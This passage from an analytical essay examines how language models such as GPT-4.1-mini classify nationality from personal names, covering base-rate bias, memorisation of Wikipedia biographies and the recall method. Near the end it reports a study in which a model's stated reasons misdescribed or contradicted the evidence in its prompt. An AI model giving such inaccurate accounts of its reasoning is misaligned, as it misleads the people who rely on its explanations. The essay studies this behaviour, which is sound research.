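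Step 2 assumes that people's first names and surnames are unrelated within a country. The assumption fails for communities with their own naming customs, such as Kenyan Sikhs, because a Sikh first name makes a Sikh surname much more likely. The academic data also record where people work, so a Chinese researcher at a Canadian university counts as Canadian, which makes names look more widely shared between nationalities than they are. Population registers would be a better source where available.

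The ideal guesser also shows the highest accuracy possible from name frequencies alone. If it could get only 75% of Inoshita's test right, the recall method, which scored 81.4%, would have to use something else as well, such as memory of the individual. But a guesser built from incomplete counts is less accurate than the ideal one, so a model could beat it by a few points without such a memory.

Ming and colleagues also tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on up to 50 names from each of 99 countries. It chose the right country 58.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when they merged the countries into 39 groups and to 79.1% with 12 groups, so about 40% of its errors (16.7/41.4) stayed within one of the 39 groups and about half within one of the 12. The researchers attribute the low accuracy for countries mainly to confusion between closely related ones. But about half of the errors crossed even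 the broadest groups, perhaps partly because many academics work abroad.

### Scoring probabilities instead of single answers

A single answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose one model gives the surname shared by Argentines and Uruguayans a 92% chance of being Argentine, and another gives it 60%. Both answer "Argentine" and get 5 of the 11 people right, so they have the same accuracy and the same near misses.

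The logarithmic score can distinguish them. It penalises a model by −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct nationality. The average penalty for the 11 people is 1.42 for the first model and 0.73 for the second. The lowest possible average is 0.69, which requires giving "Uruguayan" a probability of 6/11, its true share.

With probabilities, we can also correct for the wrong base rate. If the first model's 92% and 8% reflect the real populations, we can divide each by its country's population and recover the ratio of 5 to 6, which makes "Uruguayan" the best answer for the test. We could not have learned from the answer "Argentine" alone that the model's information about the surname was accurate.

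Inoshita's ranked lists of five answers give some of this information. The zero-shot prompt's first answer is correct for 75.9% of names, and the correct nationality is among its first five for 87.7%. So for about half of its errors, the correct nationality is further down the list, as it is for 44% of the SVM's errors. For the other half, or 12.3% of all names, it is not on the list. A slight preference for the larger of two neighbouring countries is unlikely to explain these errors, because it would normally leave the smaller country in second place.

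Asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers may not give good estimates of probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested whether language models could produce an answer with a requested probability, such as "1" in 40% of cases. As the requested probability rose, the models switched almost abruptly from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other. Guessing a nationality is a different task from following a stated probability, but a model that slightly favours "Argentine" might likewise give that answer almost every time. A majority vote over five answers raised accuracy in Inoshita's study by only 0.4 points, which would make sense if the five usually agreed.

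A more direct method is to read the probabilities that the model computes for each possible answer, when its developer makes them available. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate a model's prior, meaning its preference among the answers before it gets any evidence. The paper treats the logarithm of the odds between two answers as the sum of the prior, the evidence in the prompt and random noise. The choice model separates the same two influences, with preference as the prior and similarity as the evidence.

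In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet someone had shifted the letters to encode a message. There was no message, so all 26 answers were equally plausible. All three models still favoured some answers, and one, Gemma 3 4B, strongly favoured one particular shift. The researchers suggest this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of three.

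For nationalities, we could replace the name with "name withheld" and record the probability the model gives each of the 99 answers. We could also average the model's probabilities over the whole test. The nationalities are about equally common in the test, so each should average about 1%, and an average of 3% for "American" would suggest a preference for that answer. But Cheng and colleagues tested their method only on prompts with no useful evidence, so it may not separate prior from evidence as well when the prompt contains a real name.

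### Accuracy on common and rare nationalities

If models favour common answers, we might expect them to do worse on the least frequent of Inoshita's three groups of 33 nationalities. The last column shows how much the share of errors rises from the most frequent group to the least frequent.

| System | Accuracy, most frequent third | Accuracy, least frequent third | Relative fall in accuracy | Relative rise in errors |
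|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| fastText | 0.281 | 0.201 | 28.4% | 11% |
| CNN | 0.439 | 0.383 | 12.9% | 10% |
| BiLSTM | 0.407 | 0.359 | 12.0% | 8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.481 | 0.372 | 22.6% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 0.794 | 0.725 | 8.7% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, recall method | 0.839 | 0.796 | 5.0% | 27% |

The zero-shot prompt depends less on frequency than XLM-RoBERTa does when measured by the fall in accuracy, but more when measured by the rise in errors, because it makes so few errors on the most frequent third. Inoshita's two papers also explain the SVM's 0.3% fall in accuracy differently. The January paper interprets it as a sign of extremely high robustness, while the follow-up attributes it to uniformly low accuracy.

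These groups reflect how often each nationality appears in Inoshita's dataset, not in the text from which GPT-4.1-mini learned. Every nationality has between 500 and 800 names, so the most common has at most 1.6 times as many as the rarest. In six of the regions, all 39 nationalities have the maximum of 640 training names. The top group can't hold all 39, so some nationalities in the middle group are just as frequent as those in the top one. Belarusians and Russians have the same number of training names, though Russia has about 15 times as many people as Belarus, and its share of the world's text is probably larger by an even greater factor.

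Inoshita attributes the decline to imbalances in earlier training text, but such a decline can happen without earlier training. The CNN, the BiLSTM and fastText learned only from the list of names, and their accuracy still fell by 12% to 28%. The rarest nationalities may have names that are harder to classify, or some types of model may need more examples than others.

Wikipedia's counts of people of each nationality, from before Inoshita capped the groups, would be more informative. For each pair of nationalities, we could compare the choice model's preference with the ratio of these counts. If the preference grew in proportion to the ratio, the model would be behaving as though it had learned its base rates from Wikipedia or from text with a similar mix of nationalities. If the two were unrelated, we would need another explanation for the one-sided errors.

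### Research on models favouring probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would favour probable answers because developers train them to predict text. By Bayes' rule, the best continuation of a text is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

When several outputs could fit the input, the second factor favours the one that is most common in general. McCoy and colleagues argue that this should happen even when only one output is correct, because a model's estimate of the first factor is imperfect.

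They tested this on tasks with a single correct answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to put a reversed list of words back in order, it was 97% accurate for probable sentences and 53% accurate for improbable ones. GPT-4 also counted 30 letters when there were 29, and 30 is a much more common number in text. This is also a near miss and, like "Argentine" for a Uruguayan, it errs towards the more common option.

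OpenAI later trained its o1 model specifically for reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning* that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests but was still more accurate when the correct output was probable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including reasoning models, are still extremely biased towards certain answers, some towards "yes" and others towards "no".

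Some nationalities are better known than others. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how such differences affect models' accuracy. They wrote several versions of the same multiple-choice questions, keeping the correct answer but changing how popular the three wrong ones were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67.3% right when all the wrong answers were less popular than the correct one, and 58.7% when they were all more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 55.4%.

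The results for smaller open models are less clear. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with less popular wrong answers and 45.5% with more popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous wrong answers are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. In the test with more popular wrong answers, every wrong option was more popular than the correct one by design, so we can learn almost nothing about the models from the reported finding that 99.8% of errors across five models went to a more popular option.

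A model can prefer popular answers even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures. Following those figures would have been more accurate.

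Lehmann and colleagues isolated the effect of popularity by selecting pairs in which it was unrelated to the order of the options, to word associations and to whether the model's own figures were right. On these pairs, the models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was the more popular one. The order of the options usually had a larger effect than popularity. The largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures than the smallest did, and all of them did so more when they wrote out their reasoning first.

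GPT-4.1-mini could similarly have information that would identify a Uruguayan and still answer "Argentine". In Inoshita's test, however, writing out an analysis of the name's features did not help the model, and the relative fall from the most to the least frequent nationalities grew from 8.7% to 11.7%. With the recall method, which prompts the model about people who have the name instead, the fall was only 5.0%.

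## Find out whether the model remembers the person

Every name in Inoshita's test is the title of an English Wikipedia article. Park took the titles from a copy of the site dated 1 June 2020, so these people had articles almost five years before the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1-mini. A Wikipedia biography usually gives the person's nationality in its first sentence, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so when the model gets a name right, it may be remembering the article.

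AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, tested 12 language models on names from the same collection. GPT-4o did best, getting 76% of nationalities right. The researchers warn that models have undoubtedly memorised some of the entries.

Facts about a particular person and naming customs are both world knowledge, but only the customs help a model classify people who weren't in its training data. A model trained on text about one Belarusian called Nataliya Moroz can label her correctly without having learned anything that would help it label other Belarusians. A demographer with a list of a town's residents needs a model that has learned the customs, because few of the residents will have a Wikipedia article.

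Park's program is an extreme example. It gives a probability of exactly 1.0 when a name exists in Wikipedia, as with Shinzo Abe, so it apparently looks such names up. It judges other names by spelling. Park reports that the program's classifier got 55.1% of the test names right. Ming and colleagues found that the finished program got 95.8% of Wikipedia names right, but only 46.7% of academic authors' names. They note that it had trained on the full Wikipedia collection. Anyone who saw only the 95.8% would greatly overestimate how well the program judges a stranger's name.

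### How much memory would be enough

Suppose a model remembers a share m of the people in the test and labels them all correctly. It judges everyone else by spelling, with accuracy g. Then

accuracy = m + (1 − m) × g

Inoshita's SVM, which uses only spelling, gets 48.1% right, and the zero-shot prompt gets 75.9%. A model that remembered a fraction m of the people and classified the rest as accurately as the SVM would have an accuracy of m + (1 − m) × 0.481, which equals 0.759 when m = 0.54. A model could therefore match the zero-shot prompt by remembering 54% of the people, without knowing any naming customs.

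Such a model would also lead the SVM by the most where the categories are finest. Its lead is m × (1 − g), or 0.28 for nationalities, 0.17 for regions and 0.13 for continents. Memory of individuals would produce the same pattern that Inoshita took as a sign of finer knowledge about countries.

This calculation doesn't measure how many people GPT-4.1-mini remembers, but it does affect how we interpret near misses. A model makes no error when it correctly remembers someone's nationality, so all of the imaginary model's errors come from people it doesn't remember. If those people are typical of the test, its near-miss rate is 37.8%, the same as the SVM's.

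### A French actor with an Italian name

Researchers faced the same problem in 2019 with BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words, so researchers could test it with the LAMA benchmark, a set of incomplete sentences about facts. (Inoshita's recall method, also called LAMA, is unrelated.) The benchmark's creators had reported that BERT did about as well as a database of facts extracted automatically from text.

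In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) doubted that BERT had learned all these facts. It correctly predicted "French" as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but predicted "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also predicted "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors. The error on Ceccaldi gives us reason to doubt that BERT had learned Marais's native language, even though it predicted that correctly.

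To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed questions with helpful names in two steps. They first removed the 12% of questions whose answer was part of the name, such as "Which company makes the Apple Watch?"

They then tested people's names. For Jean Marais, for example, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, and asked the same about "Marais". If "French" was among BERT's top three answers for either word, they removed the question. This step removed 58% of the questions about native languages in the main part of the benchmark, and 56% of those about nationality.

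For comparison, they built a version of BERT that received an entity vector instead of the person's name. An entity vector is a list of numbers representing a Wikipedia article, computed from the article's links and the words associated with it. The vector identified the person without giving the spelling of the name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the types of question.

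| Input | All questions | Answer not in the name | Other helpful names also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with names | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT with entity vectors instead of names | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The two versions scored about the same at first, but when the helpful names were removed, BERT lost 9.0 points and the version with entity vectors lost only 0.9. Most of BERT's loss came from removing names that contained the answer. Removing helpful personal names lowered its score by another 2.1 points. That 2.1-point drop is an average over more than 40 types of question, but the personal-name step applied to only seven of them, so the average loss on those seven must have been about 13 points.

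BERT's answer for Ceccaldi was wrong but plausible, since Italy borders France and Italian is related to French. *BERT-kNN* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) gives a similar example. Hans Gefors was born in Stockholm, but BERT's top three answers were Oslo, Copenhagen and Bergen. All three are Scandinavian cities, so these are near misses that BERT could have made from the form of the name alone.

Training a model on text about someone doesn't guarantee that it will remember them. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, but Kassner and Schütze improved its answers by adding a step that looked up relevant Wikipedia articles for each question. On questions about the dates and places of people's births and deaths, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 48.6%.

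### What later models changed

BERT is now mainly of historical interest. Later models are much larger, were trained on far more text and remember more people. One model that AlNuaimi and colleagues tested correctly gave Sho Yano's nationality as American and also gave his exact date of birth, which it could not have inferred from knowledge of Japanese or American names.

AlNuaimi and colleagues nevertheless think memorisation was limited. They asked the models for each person's country of origin as well as nationality, and the two answers differed in only 0.8% of cases. One such case was the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who was born in Berlin and became an American. But most people are citizens of the country they come from, so even a model that remembered everyone would rarely give two different answers.

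Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a stricter way to identify remembered facts. They counted an answer as remembered only if it met four conditions:

1. The answer is correct.
2. It is among the model's top three answers for at least five wordings of the question.
3. The subject's Wikipedia page gets more than 1,000 views.
4. Neither the name nor the wording suggests the answer by itself.

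From the same pool of facts, this method found 191 that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, remembered. For two versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, it found 580 and 601. The later models seem to remember more, although these conditions also exclude many facts that a model does remember.

Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 correct answers by GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recalled from memory. They found that the model could have guessed 510 of them from the name or the wording. A correct answer about a person with a typical name is therefore weak evidence of memory, even in a model that can remember people.

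### How the recall method works

Inoshita's recall method uses GPT-4.1-mini's memory deliberately. For each name, it works in four steps:

1. One prompt asks for up to four real, famous people with exactly this name or a very similar one. A second prompt asks for up to four athletes or entertainers. The model gives each person's nationality, chosen from the list of 99.
2. The program combines the two lists and counts the nationalities. There can be up to eight votes, and someone who appears on both lists counts twice.
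3. The most frequent nationality wins. If there is a tie, the order in which the model listed the people decides.
4. If both lists are empty, as happened for 17–18% of the names, the program asks for the nationality directly.

Another prompt then suggests nationalities to fill the remaining places in the top five, but the first answer is already fixed.

The recall method got 81.7% of nationalities right, compared with 77.6% for self-reflection, the best of the other prompts. Its lead was larger when the task was to name one of the 14 regions (85.7% against 75.1%).

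Inoshita then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full method scored 0.814 in this test and 0.750 without the two recall prompts, a loss of 6.4 points or about 480 people. The recall prompts can only help with the roughly 82% of names for which they produce a person, so their average benefit on those names is nearly eight points.

Removing one of the two prompts lowered the score by only 0.002. Inoshita describes this as synergy, because removing both lowered it by much more than the two separate losses combined. A simpler explanation is that the prompts are largely interchangeable. Either one alone scores 0.812, so adding the other barely raises the score.

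The recall method also introduces new errors. Self-reflection correctly labelled Guillermo Cerda as Mexican, but the recall method answered "Chilean". The recall method also labelled Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, as French, and Mohammed Muftawu, a Ghanaian, as German. Inoshita attributes such errors to famous namesakes whose nationalities outvote the right one. "German" is an unlikely guess from the spelling of "Mohammed Muftawu", so such errors suggest that the listed people affect the answer. The new errors are often far misses, and the recall method's near-miss rate is slightly lower than self-reflection's.

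### What the recall method proves

The improvement from 0.750 to 0.814 could have several sources, because a vote can be based on the person in the test, a real namesake or someone the model has invented.

Some of the corrected errors suggest that the model remembers the person. With self-reflection, it labelled the Kenyan Santokh Singh Matharu as Indian and the Brazilian Carina Damm as German, labels that fit their names, but it got both right with the recall method. Everyone in the test has a Wikipedia article, so asking for real people with "this exact name" is almost the same as asking the model to remember the article. That part of the improvement would disappear for people the model doesn't know about.

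Counting the nationalities of namesakes would be more useful. If the model lists five Argentines and one Uruguayan with a surname, the counts give a rough estimate of how common the surname is in each country. This would also help with people the model doesn't know, though famous people are not a representative sample of a country's population.

The model may also have invented some of the people. The prompts tell it to include only people it is confident exist, but the program checks only that each entry is complete and that the nationality is on the list. The paper reports no check of whether the people exist or whether their nationalities are right. If the model invented an Ivan Petrovich and labelled him Russian, the entry would reflect only its guess that the name is Russian.

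Asking a model to be confident may not prevent this. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. They controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, for example how often a surname ending in "-kov" went with a Russian birthplace. They trained small language models on half of the profiles, then taught them to answer "I don't know" about people whose profiles they had not been trained on.

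The more closely surnames and attributes were linked, the less often the models declined to answer questions about people who weren't in their training data. The models also recalled less about the people who were. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in GPT-5 and three other large models. When the things named in a question and in the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the models were more confident and repeated the answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. For example, when asked which society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which is closely associated with computer scientists. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A confident, repeated answer is therefore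 not a reliable sign of memory.

However, invented people probably don't explain the whole improvement. If they only reflected the model's first guess, listing them would not correct many errors. Voting alone doesn't seem to help much, since a majority vote over five direct answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The lists probably contain some real information, but we can't tell how much of it is about the people in the test.

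Anyone with the lists could check by looking up every listed person, deleting the invented ones and the person in the test, and recounting the votes. If accuracy fell to about 75%, the improvement came from remembering the people in the test. If accuracy stayed near 81%, the improvement came from real namesakes, and the method should also help with strangers.

### Two checks on the original names

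We can also test the zero-shot prompt for memory without collecting new names, by asking the model for each person's year of birth. A name reveals very little about when someone was born. When AlNuaimi and colleagues asked 12 models for the birth dates of Florida voters, the best model was off by 15.0 years on average, while answering 1970 for everyone would have been off by 16.2 years. If a model often gives the exact year for people in Inoshita's test, it must remember many of them.

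Park found the people through Wikipedia's birth-year categories, so the correct years are easy to obtain. Some answers will be right by chance, especially as models tend to give round years such as 1990. We can estimate how many by shuffling the correct years among the people and counting the matches again.

We can then compare the model's accuracy on nationalities for people whose birth year it gives correctly and people whose birth year it doesn't. If accuracy were 95% for the first group and 55% for the second, the 55% would be the better guide to how well the model classifies unfamiliar people. The second group might still include some people whose nationality the model can recall but whose birth year it can't.

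The other check, which Saynova and colleagues also used, relies on Wikipedia page views. If the model relies on memory, it should do better on people whose articles get many views. Famous people might also have names that are easier to classify, so we need to make the same comparison for the SVM, which has no information about who is famous. If the language model's accuracy rises by 20 points from the least viewed to the most viewed people and the SVM's rises by 3, fame itself probably accounts for most of the difference.

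Wrong labels can hide the fact that a model remembers a person. AlNuaimi and colleagues found that Park's data list the Brazilian hurdler Jailma de Lima and the Cuban cyclist Dania Pérez as American. Language models gave their real nationalities and were marked wrong. An analysis of near misses would count the correct answer "Brazilian" for de Lima as a far miss.

### Names the model cannot have memorised

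The most direct solution is to use the names of people the model can't have read about. There are four ways to find such people, each with its own difficulty.

| Names | Why memory of the bearer can't help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Private people | Little or no public text mentions them | Records often give race or religion, not nationality |
| People who became known after the model's training | The training text is older than their fame | A new article may be about someone who was already known |
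| New combinations of real first names and surnames | Nobody in the test bears the combined name | Some combinations would be unusual in real life |
| Invented names | The bearer doesn't exist | There is no true nationality |

Voter records are a good source of private people. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) used them to test six language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For the American voters in the table below, the models saw only the name. The categories were equally common, except among the members of parliament.

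| People | Categories | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida voters | 4 racial groups | 69.7% | 82.8% |
| North Carolina voters | 4 racial groups | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| Lebanese voters | 7 religious sects | 44.8% | 64.3% |
| Members of India's parliament | 2 caste or tribal categories | not reported | 99.2% |
| Landowners in Bihar, India | 4 caste or tribal categories | not reported | 74.0% |
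| Village heads in Rajasthan, India | 4 caste or tribal categories | not reported | 57.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini did far better than chance (25%) on the American voters and about three times as well as chance on the Lebanese voters. It probably didn't remember individual voters, because the Lebanese file is not online and researchers have to request the Florida file. The model must have learned something general about names, though this could be either naming customs or character patterns.

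North Carolina publishes its voter file online, so the models may have been trained on it. Five of the six models did better there than in Florida, by 1.4 to 3.2 points, and Gemini did slightly worse. The gains might be a small effect of memory, but the North Carolina names could also be easier to classify.

Gemini was almost perfect on Indian members of parliament and much less accurate on village heads. Memory could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the groups. The politicians came from only two categories, both with seats reserved by law, while the village heads came from four. Names are also more informative in some states than in others. Dasanaike points out that many surnames in Bihar indicate caste, while names in Rajasthan lack consistent caste markers. Gemini correctly classified 74.0% of the landowners in Bihar, even though they are not public figures. A fairer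 test would compare politicians and village heads from the same two categories and the same state.

Comparing results from different studies has similar problems. GPT-4o identified the nationality of 76% of people in a test of Wikipedia names, but only 54.4% when Ming and colleagues tested it on academic authors. Most academics are less famous than people with Wikipedia articles, so the gap could arise because GPT-4o remembers fewer of them. However, Americans made up 27% of the Wikipedia test, while no country dominated the academic one. The academic labels are also less reliable because they come from people's workplaces, and GPT-4o rated only 84% of a sample of them as plausible.

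Accuracy can fall when the names come from a different source, even if the model remembers the people just as well. Ming and colleagues trained their own classifier on academic authors. It classified 69.9% of other academics correctly but only 55.2% of Wikipedia names. To measure memory, we therefore need to run a pattern-only model on both sets of names and see how much more the language model's accuracy falls than the pattern-only model's.

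The best evidence on people who became known after training comes from BERT. Kassner and Schütze collected facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's training. BERT got 18.8% of them right, and 29.1% of similar older facts. Its accuracy on pages it couldn't have read was about two thirds of its accuracy on the older facts, though the two sets covered slightly different types of fact.

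We could repeat this for nationality by applying Park's procedure to a recent copy of Wikipedia and keeping only people whose articles appeared after the model was trained. A new article can be about a nineteenth-century painter, so we should also check that the person had no press coverage before then. Young athletes would be a good choice, and we could compare them with slightly older athletes of the same nationalities, whom the model may remember.

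Seboe's names were combined at random, so ChatGPT-4o could not have remembered the right answer from one person's biography. But those names were all popular and therefore easier to classify than Inoshita's. We could make a closer comparison by swapping surnames among people of the same nationality in Inoshita's test and discarding any combination that belongs to a known person.

The swapped names would combine the original first names and surnames in new ways. Suppose the language model's accuracy fell from 76% to 64% and the SVM's from 48% to 46% (invented figures). The SVM's two-point loss would show how much harder the new combinations were. The other ten points of the language model's loss would probably come from its no longer recognising the people.

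Saynova and colleagues generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles, then removed any that matched an entry in Wikidata, a large public database. GPT-2 XL still gave consistent answers for many of the remaining invented names. For example, it gave Japan as Hirashima Hideyoshi's country of citizenship and Ukraine as Serok Nuvrome's.

Sometimes the wording of the question produced the answer. GPT-2 XL assigned Balo Windhair to Canada, but "Canada" was also a likely answer when the researchers replaced the name with "he" or "she". An invented name can also affect a model's answer because it resembles a real person's name. GPT-2 XL associated the invented name Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Before using invented names, we should check that no part of them belongs to someone famous.

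Ming and colleagues had GPT-5 invent 100 names for each of 99 countries and tested their classifier on them. This test works for models other than GPT-5, which would be judging its own ideas of typical names. The classifier matched the intended country for 40.2% of the names. When the researchers merged the countries into 39 groups, it matched the group for 72.2%. So about 54% of its wrong answers (32.0/59.8) were countries in the right group.

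The classifier started from a version of BERT trained on text in many languages, so it may have used naming customs as well as spelling. But the people don't exist, so it can't have memorized anything about them, and more than half of its errors were still near misses.

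## Ask the question another way and change one clue at a time

How well GPT-4.1-mini identifies regions depends on how we ask. In Inoshita's zero-shot tests, it gave the right region for 71.5% of names when asked for the region directly. When asked for the nationality instead, it named a country in the right region for 86.2%. The trained models, which learned the two tasks separately, show no such gap.

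| System | Region when asked directly | Region implied by the nationality | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 68.2% | 67.4% | −0.8 |
| CANINE | 68.3% | 67.1% | −1.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 69.0% | 66.8% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 71.5% | 86.2% | +14.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain-of-thought | 69.7% | 82.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-consistency | 71.0% | 86.1% | +15.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, self-reflection | 75.1% | 87.0% | +11.9 |
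| GPT-4.1-mini, recall method | 85.7% | 89.1% | +3.4 |

The zero-shot prompt's two answers must contradict each other for at least 14.7% of names, or about 1,100 people. The gap is smaller for continents. When asked directly, the model named the right continent for 82.6% of people. Its nationality answers implied the right continent for at least 86.2%, because a country in the right region is also on the right continent.

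### Why the direct question is harder

Inoshita attributes the low direct score to a ceiling effect. But a ceiling can only limit an improvement, and the score fell from 75.9% for nationalities to 71.5% for regions. The model also had room to improve, since its own nationality answers imply the right region far more often than its direct answers name it.

The language model may instead define the regions differently from Inoshita. The trained models learned Inoshita's borders from thousands of labelled names. Unless the prompt listed the countries in each region, the language model had to infer the borders from region names such as "Western Europe". Inoshita puts British people in Western Europe, but the United Nations' statistical regions put Britain in Northern Europe.

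Disagreements like this would have to affect about 1,100 people to explain the whole gap, as many as the test includes from 14 nationalities combined. That seems like a lot of people for border disagreements alone to affect. They could more easily explain the gap for continents, which is at least 270 people. Inoshita treats the Middle East as a separate continent, so the answer "Africa" for an Egyptian counts as wrong, and about 730 people in the test come from that region.

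Another possibility is that the model can connect a name to a region only through a particular country. News reports are much more likely to call someone "a Guatemalan footballer" than "a footballer from Central America and the Caribbean", so the model may have learned strong links between names and countries but only weak ones between names and regions.

Inoshita's recall method, in which the model first lists people who share the name, produced results that favour this second explanation. Compared with self-reflection, it raised the implied score by only 2.1 points but the direct score by 10.6. Both methods used the same regions, so a disagreement about borders should have lowered scores under both. The program still used a direct question for the 17–18% of names for which the model recalled nobody. If the usual gap of about 15 points applied to those names, they would account for about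 2.6 points of the remaining 3.4-point gap.

Two easy tests could settle this. We could ask the model which of the 14 regions each of the 99 nationalities belongs to, without showing it any names. If it agreed with Inoshita's list almost every time, borders would not be the cause. We could also ask for the nationality and region together, in both orders. If the region improved only when the nationality came first, the model probably needs to name the nationality before it can find the region.

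Language models can also answer the same factual question differently in different languages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 800 country-related facts in 13 languages. Several models correctly answered that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English. Llama-3-70B made errors on 2.4% of questions when the language matched the country, and on 9.9% when it did not. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 4.6% and 25.8%.

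A wrong answer to one version of a question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. But right answers may overstate the models' knowledge when the language of the question matches the correct country, because a model that always named the country of the question's language would get all of those questions right without any knowledge of the people.

### Does the model identify the cultural sphere first?

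These scores conflict with Inoshita's idea that the model first identifies a cultural sphere. If the model chose a region first, a wrong region would lead to a wrong country, so the model could not score 4.4 points higher on nationalities than on regions.

The least-to-most prompt made the model work in that order, starting with the continent. Its accuracy on nationalities was 61.9%, down from 75.9% with the zero-shot prompt. Inoshita also scored the same method on the broader tasks, where it got 83.2% of continents and 66.1% of regions right.

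Inoshita attributes the low score to early mistakes that carry forward, and the figures support this, since most of the loss came before the last step. The method got the region wrong for 33.9% of names, while the zero-shot prompt's nationalities implied the wrong region for 13.8%. When the region was right, the method also got the nationality right up to 94% of the time (61.9/66.1), compared with 88% for the zero-shot prompt (75.7/86.2).

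However, this reply is not enough to defend the claim about cultural spheres. It explains the lower score only if the model is worse at judging a region before it has named a country. If the model normally worked from region to country, the same mistakes would also affect its answers under the zero-shot prompt.

A looser version of the claim could still be true, because the model's cultural spheres may not match Inoshita's regions. The model might, for example, classify a name as Spanish or Slavic before choosing a country. To test this, we could ask the model which language a name comes from and compare its answer with the main language of the country it predicts. If the direct answers were right more often than the languages implied by the predicted countries, the model could be identifying the language first.

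### Why the model's stated reasons don't settle it

Asking the model how it reached its answer may not reveal what it did. Chain-of-thought prompting also produces a written analysis, and it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 70.9%. If that analysis simply recorded what the model does without the prompt, the answers would not have changed.

A model's stated reasons can also misreport evidence in the prompt. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had models fill gaps in a database of the world's languages, such as whether a language has a certain kind of consonant. The full prompt described five related languages, five nearby ones, and known features of the language being tested. The model returned an answer and a reason of at most two sentences.

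Five annotators compared 180 of Llama-3.1-70B's reasons with the prompts. On average, they found contradictions in 20.9% of the reasons, though they agreed with each other only moderately. At least three annotators found a contradiction in 30 cases, but the model still answered correctly in 26 of those.

For Anuta, a Polynesian language, the model gave the right answer and cited the closest related language that supported it, but left out that the geographically nearest language with a recorded value supported the other answer. For Northern Amis, spoken in Taiwan, the model described the language's observed features as weak evidence, although the prompt contained no observed features. For Shan, spoken mainly in Myanmar, all the evidence supported one answer, but the model chose the other, citing "Insufficient direct evidence".

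All five annotators also missed a false reason that the model gave for a wrong answer about Garo, a language spoken in India and Bangladesh. The model stated that the languages supporting its answer were closer to Garo than those opposing it, but the nearest supporting language was 473 km away and the nearest opposing one was 121 km away.

Annotators could at least check these reasons against the prompt. With names, the evidence comes from the model's training, so we can't make the same check. GPT-4.1-mini could correctly write that "-ovich" is a Slavic ending, but it may have answered "Serbian" because its training data identified that person as Serbian.

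Wang and colleagues learned more about what the answers depended on by changing the evidence. With only basic information about the language, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the language's other features raised the score to 0.512. The score rose further to 0.782 when they also included related languages, to 0.788 when they included nearby languages instead, and to 0.909 when they included everything. The answers clearly depended on the related and nearby languages, whatever reasons the model gave.

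### Change the surname, the spelling or the birthplace

We can run the same kind of experiment on names by changing one clue and leaving the rest alone.

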